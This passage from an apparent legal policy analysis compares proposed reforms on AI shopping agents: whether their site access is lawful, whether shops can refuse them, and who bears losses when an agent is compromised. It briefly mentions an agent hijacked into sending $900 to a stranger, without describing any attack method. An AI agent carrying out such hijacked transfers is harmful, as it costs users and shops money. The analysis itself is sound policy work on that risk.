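Under one proposed reform, a user whose hijacked agent sent $900 to a stranger would lose at most $50 if they reported it promptly, and would not have to argue about who made the transfer. A user whose agent bought ten kettles would be protected only if the bank had been told of a limit on the agent's purchases. Without that condition, anyone who regretted a purchase could blame the agent.

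Banks would reasonably object to covering losses caused by software they didn't choose. This reform works better alongside provider liability, which would give banks a legal claim to recover the money from the provider. On its own, the reform would give banks another reason to block agents.

### The proposals applied to the kettle purchase

The table assumes that the shop has told the provider to keep its agent out and is large enough for Warner's bill to cover it. The last column concerns a compromise costing $1,200, as in the email example. "As now" refers to the first row.

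| Proposal | Is a local agent's entry lawful? | Is a cloud agent's entry lawful? | Can the shop refuse the agent? | Who bears the compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law in the western states | Yes, if it works like Comet | Doubtful after the letter | Yes, through its terms and by blocking | Shop $1,140, user $60 |
| Wu's presumption | Yes | Yes, unless the provider uses the session for its own ends | As now, but a letter would not make the entry a computer crime | As now |
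| Offense limited to broken barriers | Yes | Probably, if the user's consent covers the password | As now | As now |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | As now | As now | As now | Possibly the provider, if it lacked reasonable safeguards |
| AI AGENT Act | As now, with no new right | Yes, through the official interface if the provider has registered | Only on limited grounds, such as security or fraud | As now, though the FTC could penalize the provider |
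| Identification duty alone | As now, but a disguised agent would break the new duty | As now, with the same duty | Yes, more easily | As now |
| Access by agreement | Yes, if the shop agrees | Yes, if the shop agrees | Yes | Whoever the agreement makes responsible, subject to payment law |
| Duty of loyalty alone | As now | As now | As now | As now, unless the law lets victims sue for a breach |
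| Strict liability, reduced for the shop's carelessness | As now | As now | As now | Provider $858, shop $342 |
| Compulsory insurance | As now | As now | As now | The provider's insurer, but only where the provider is liable |
| Wider payment-loss limits | As now | As now | As now | As now for card payments, but the bank for most of a hijacked transfer |
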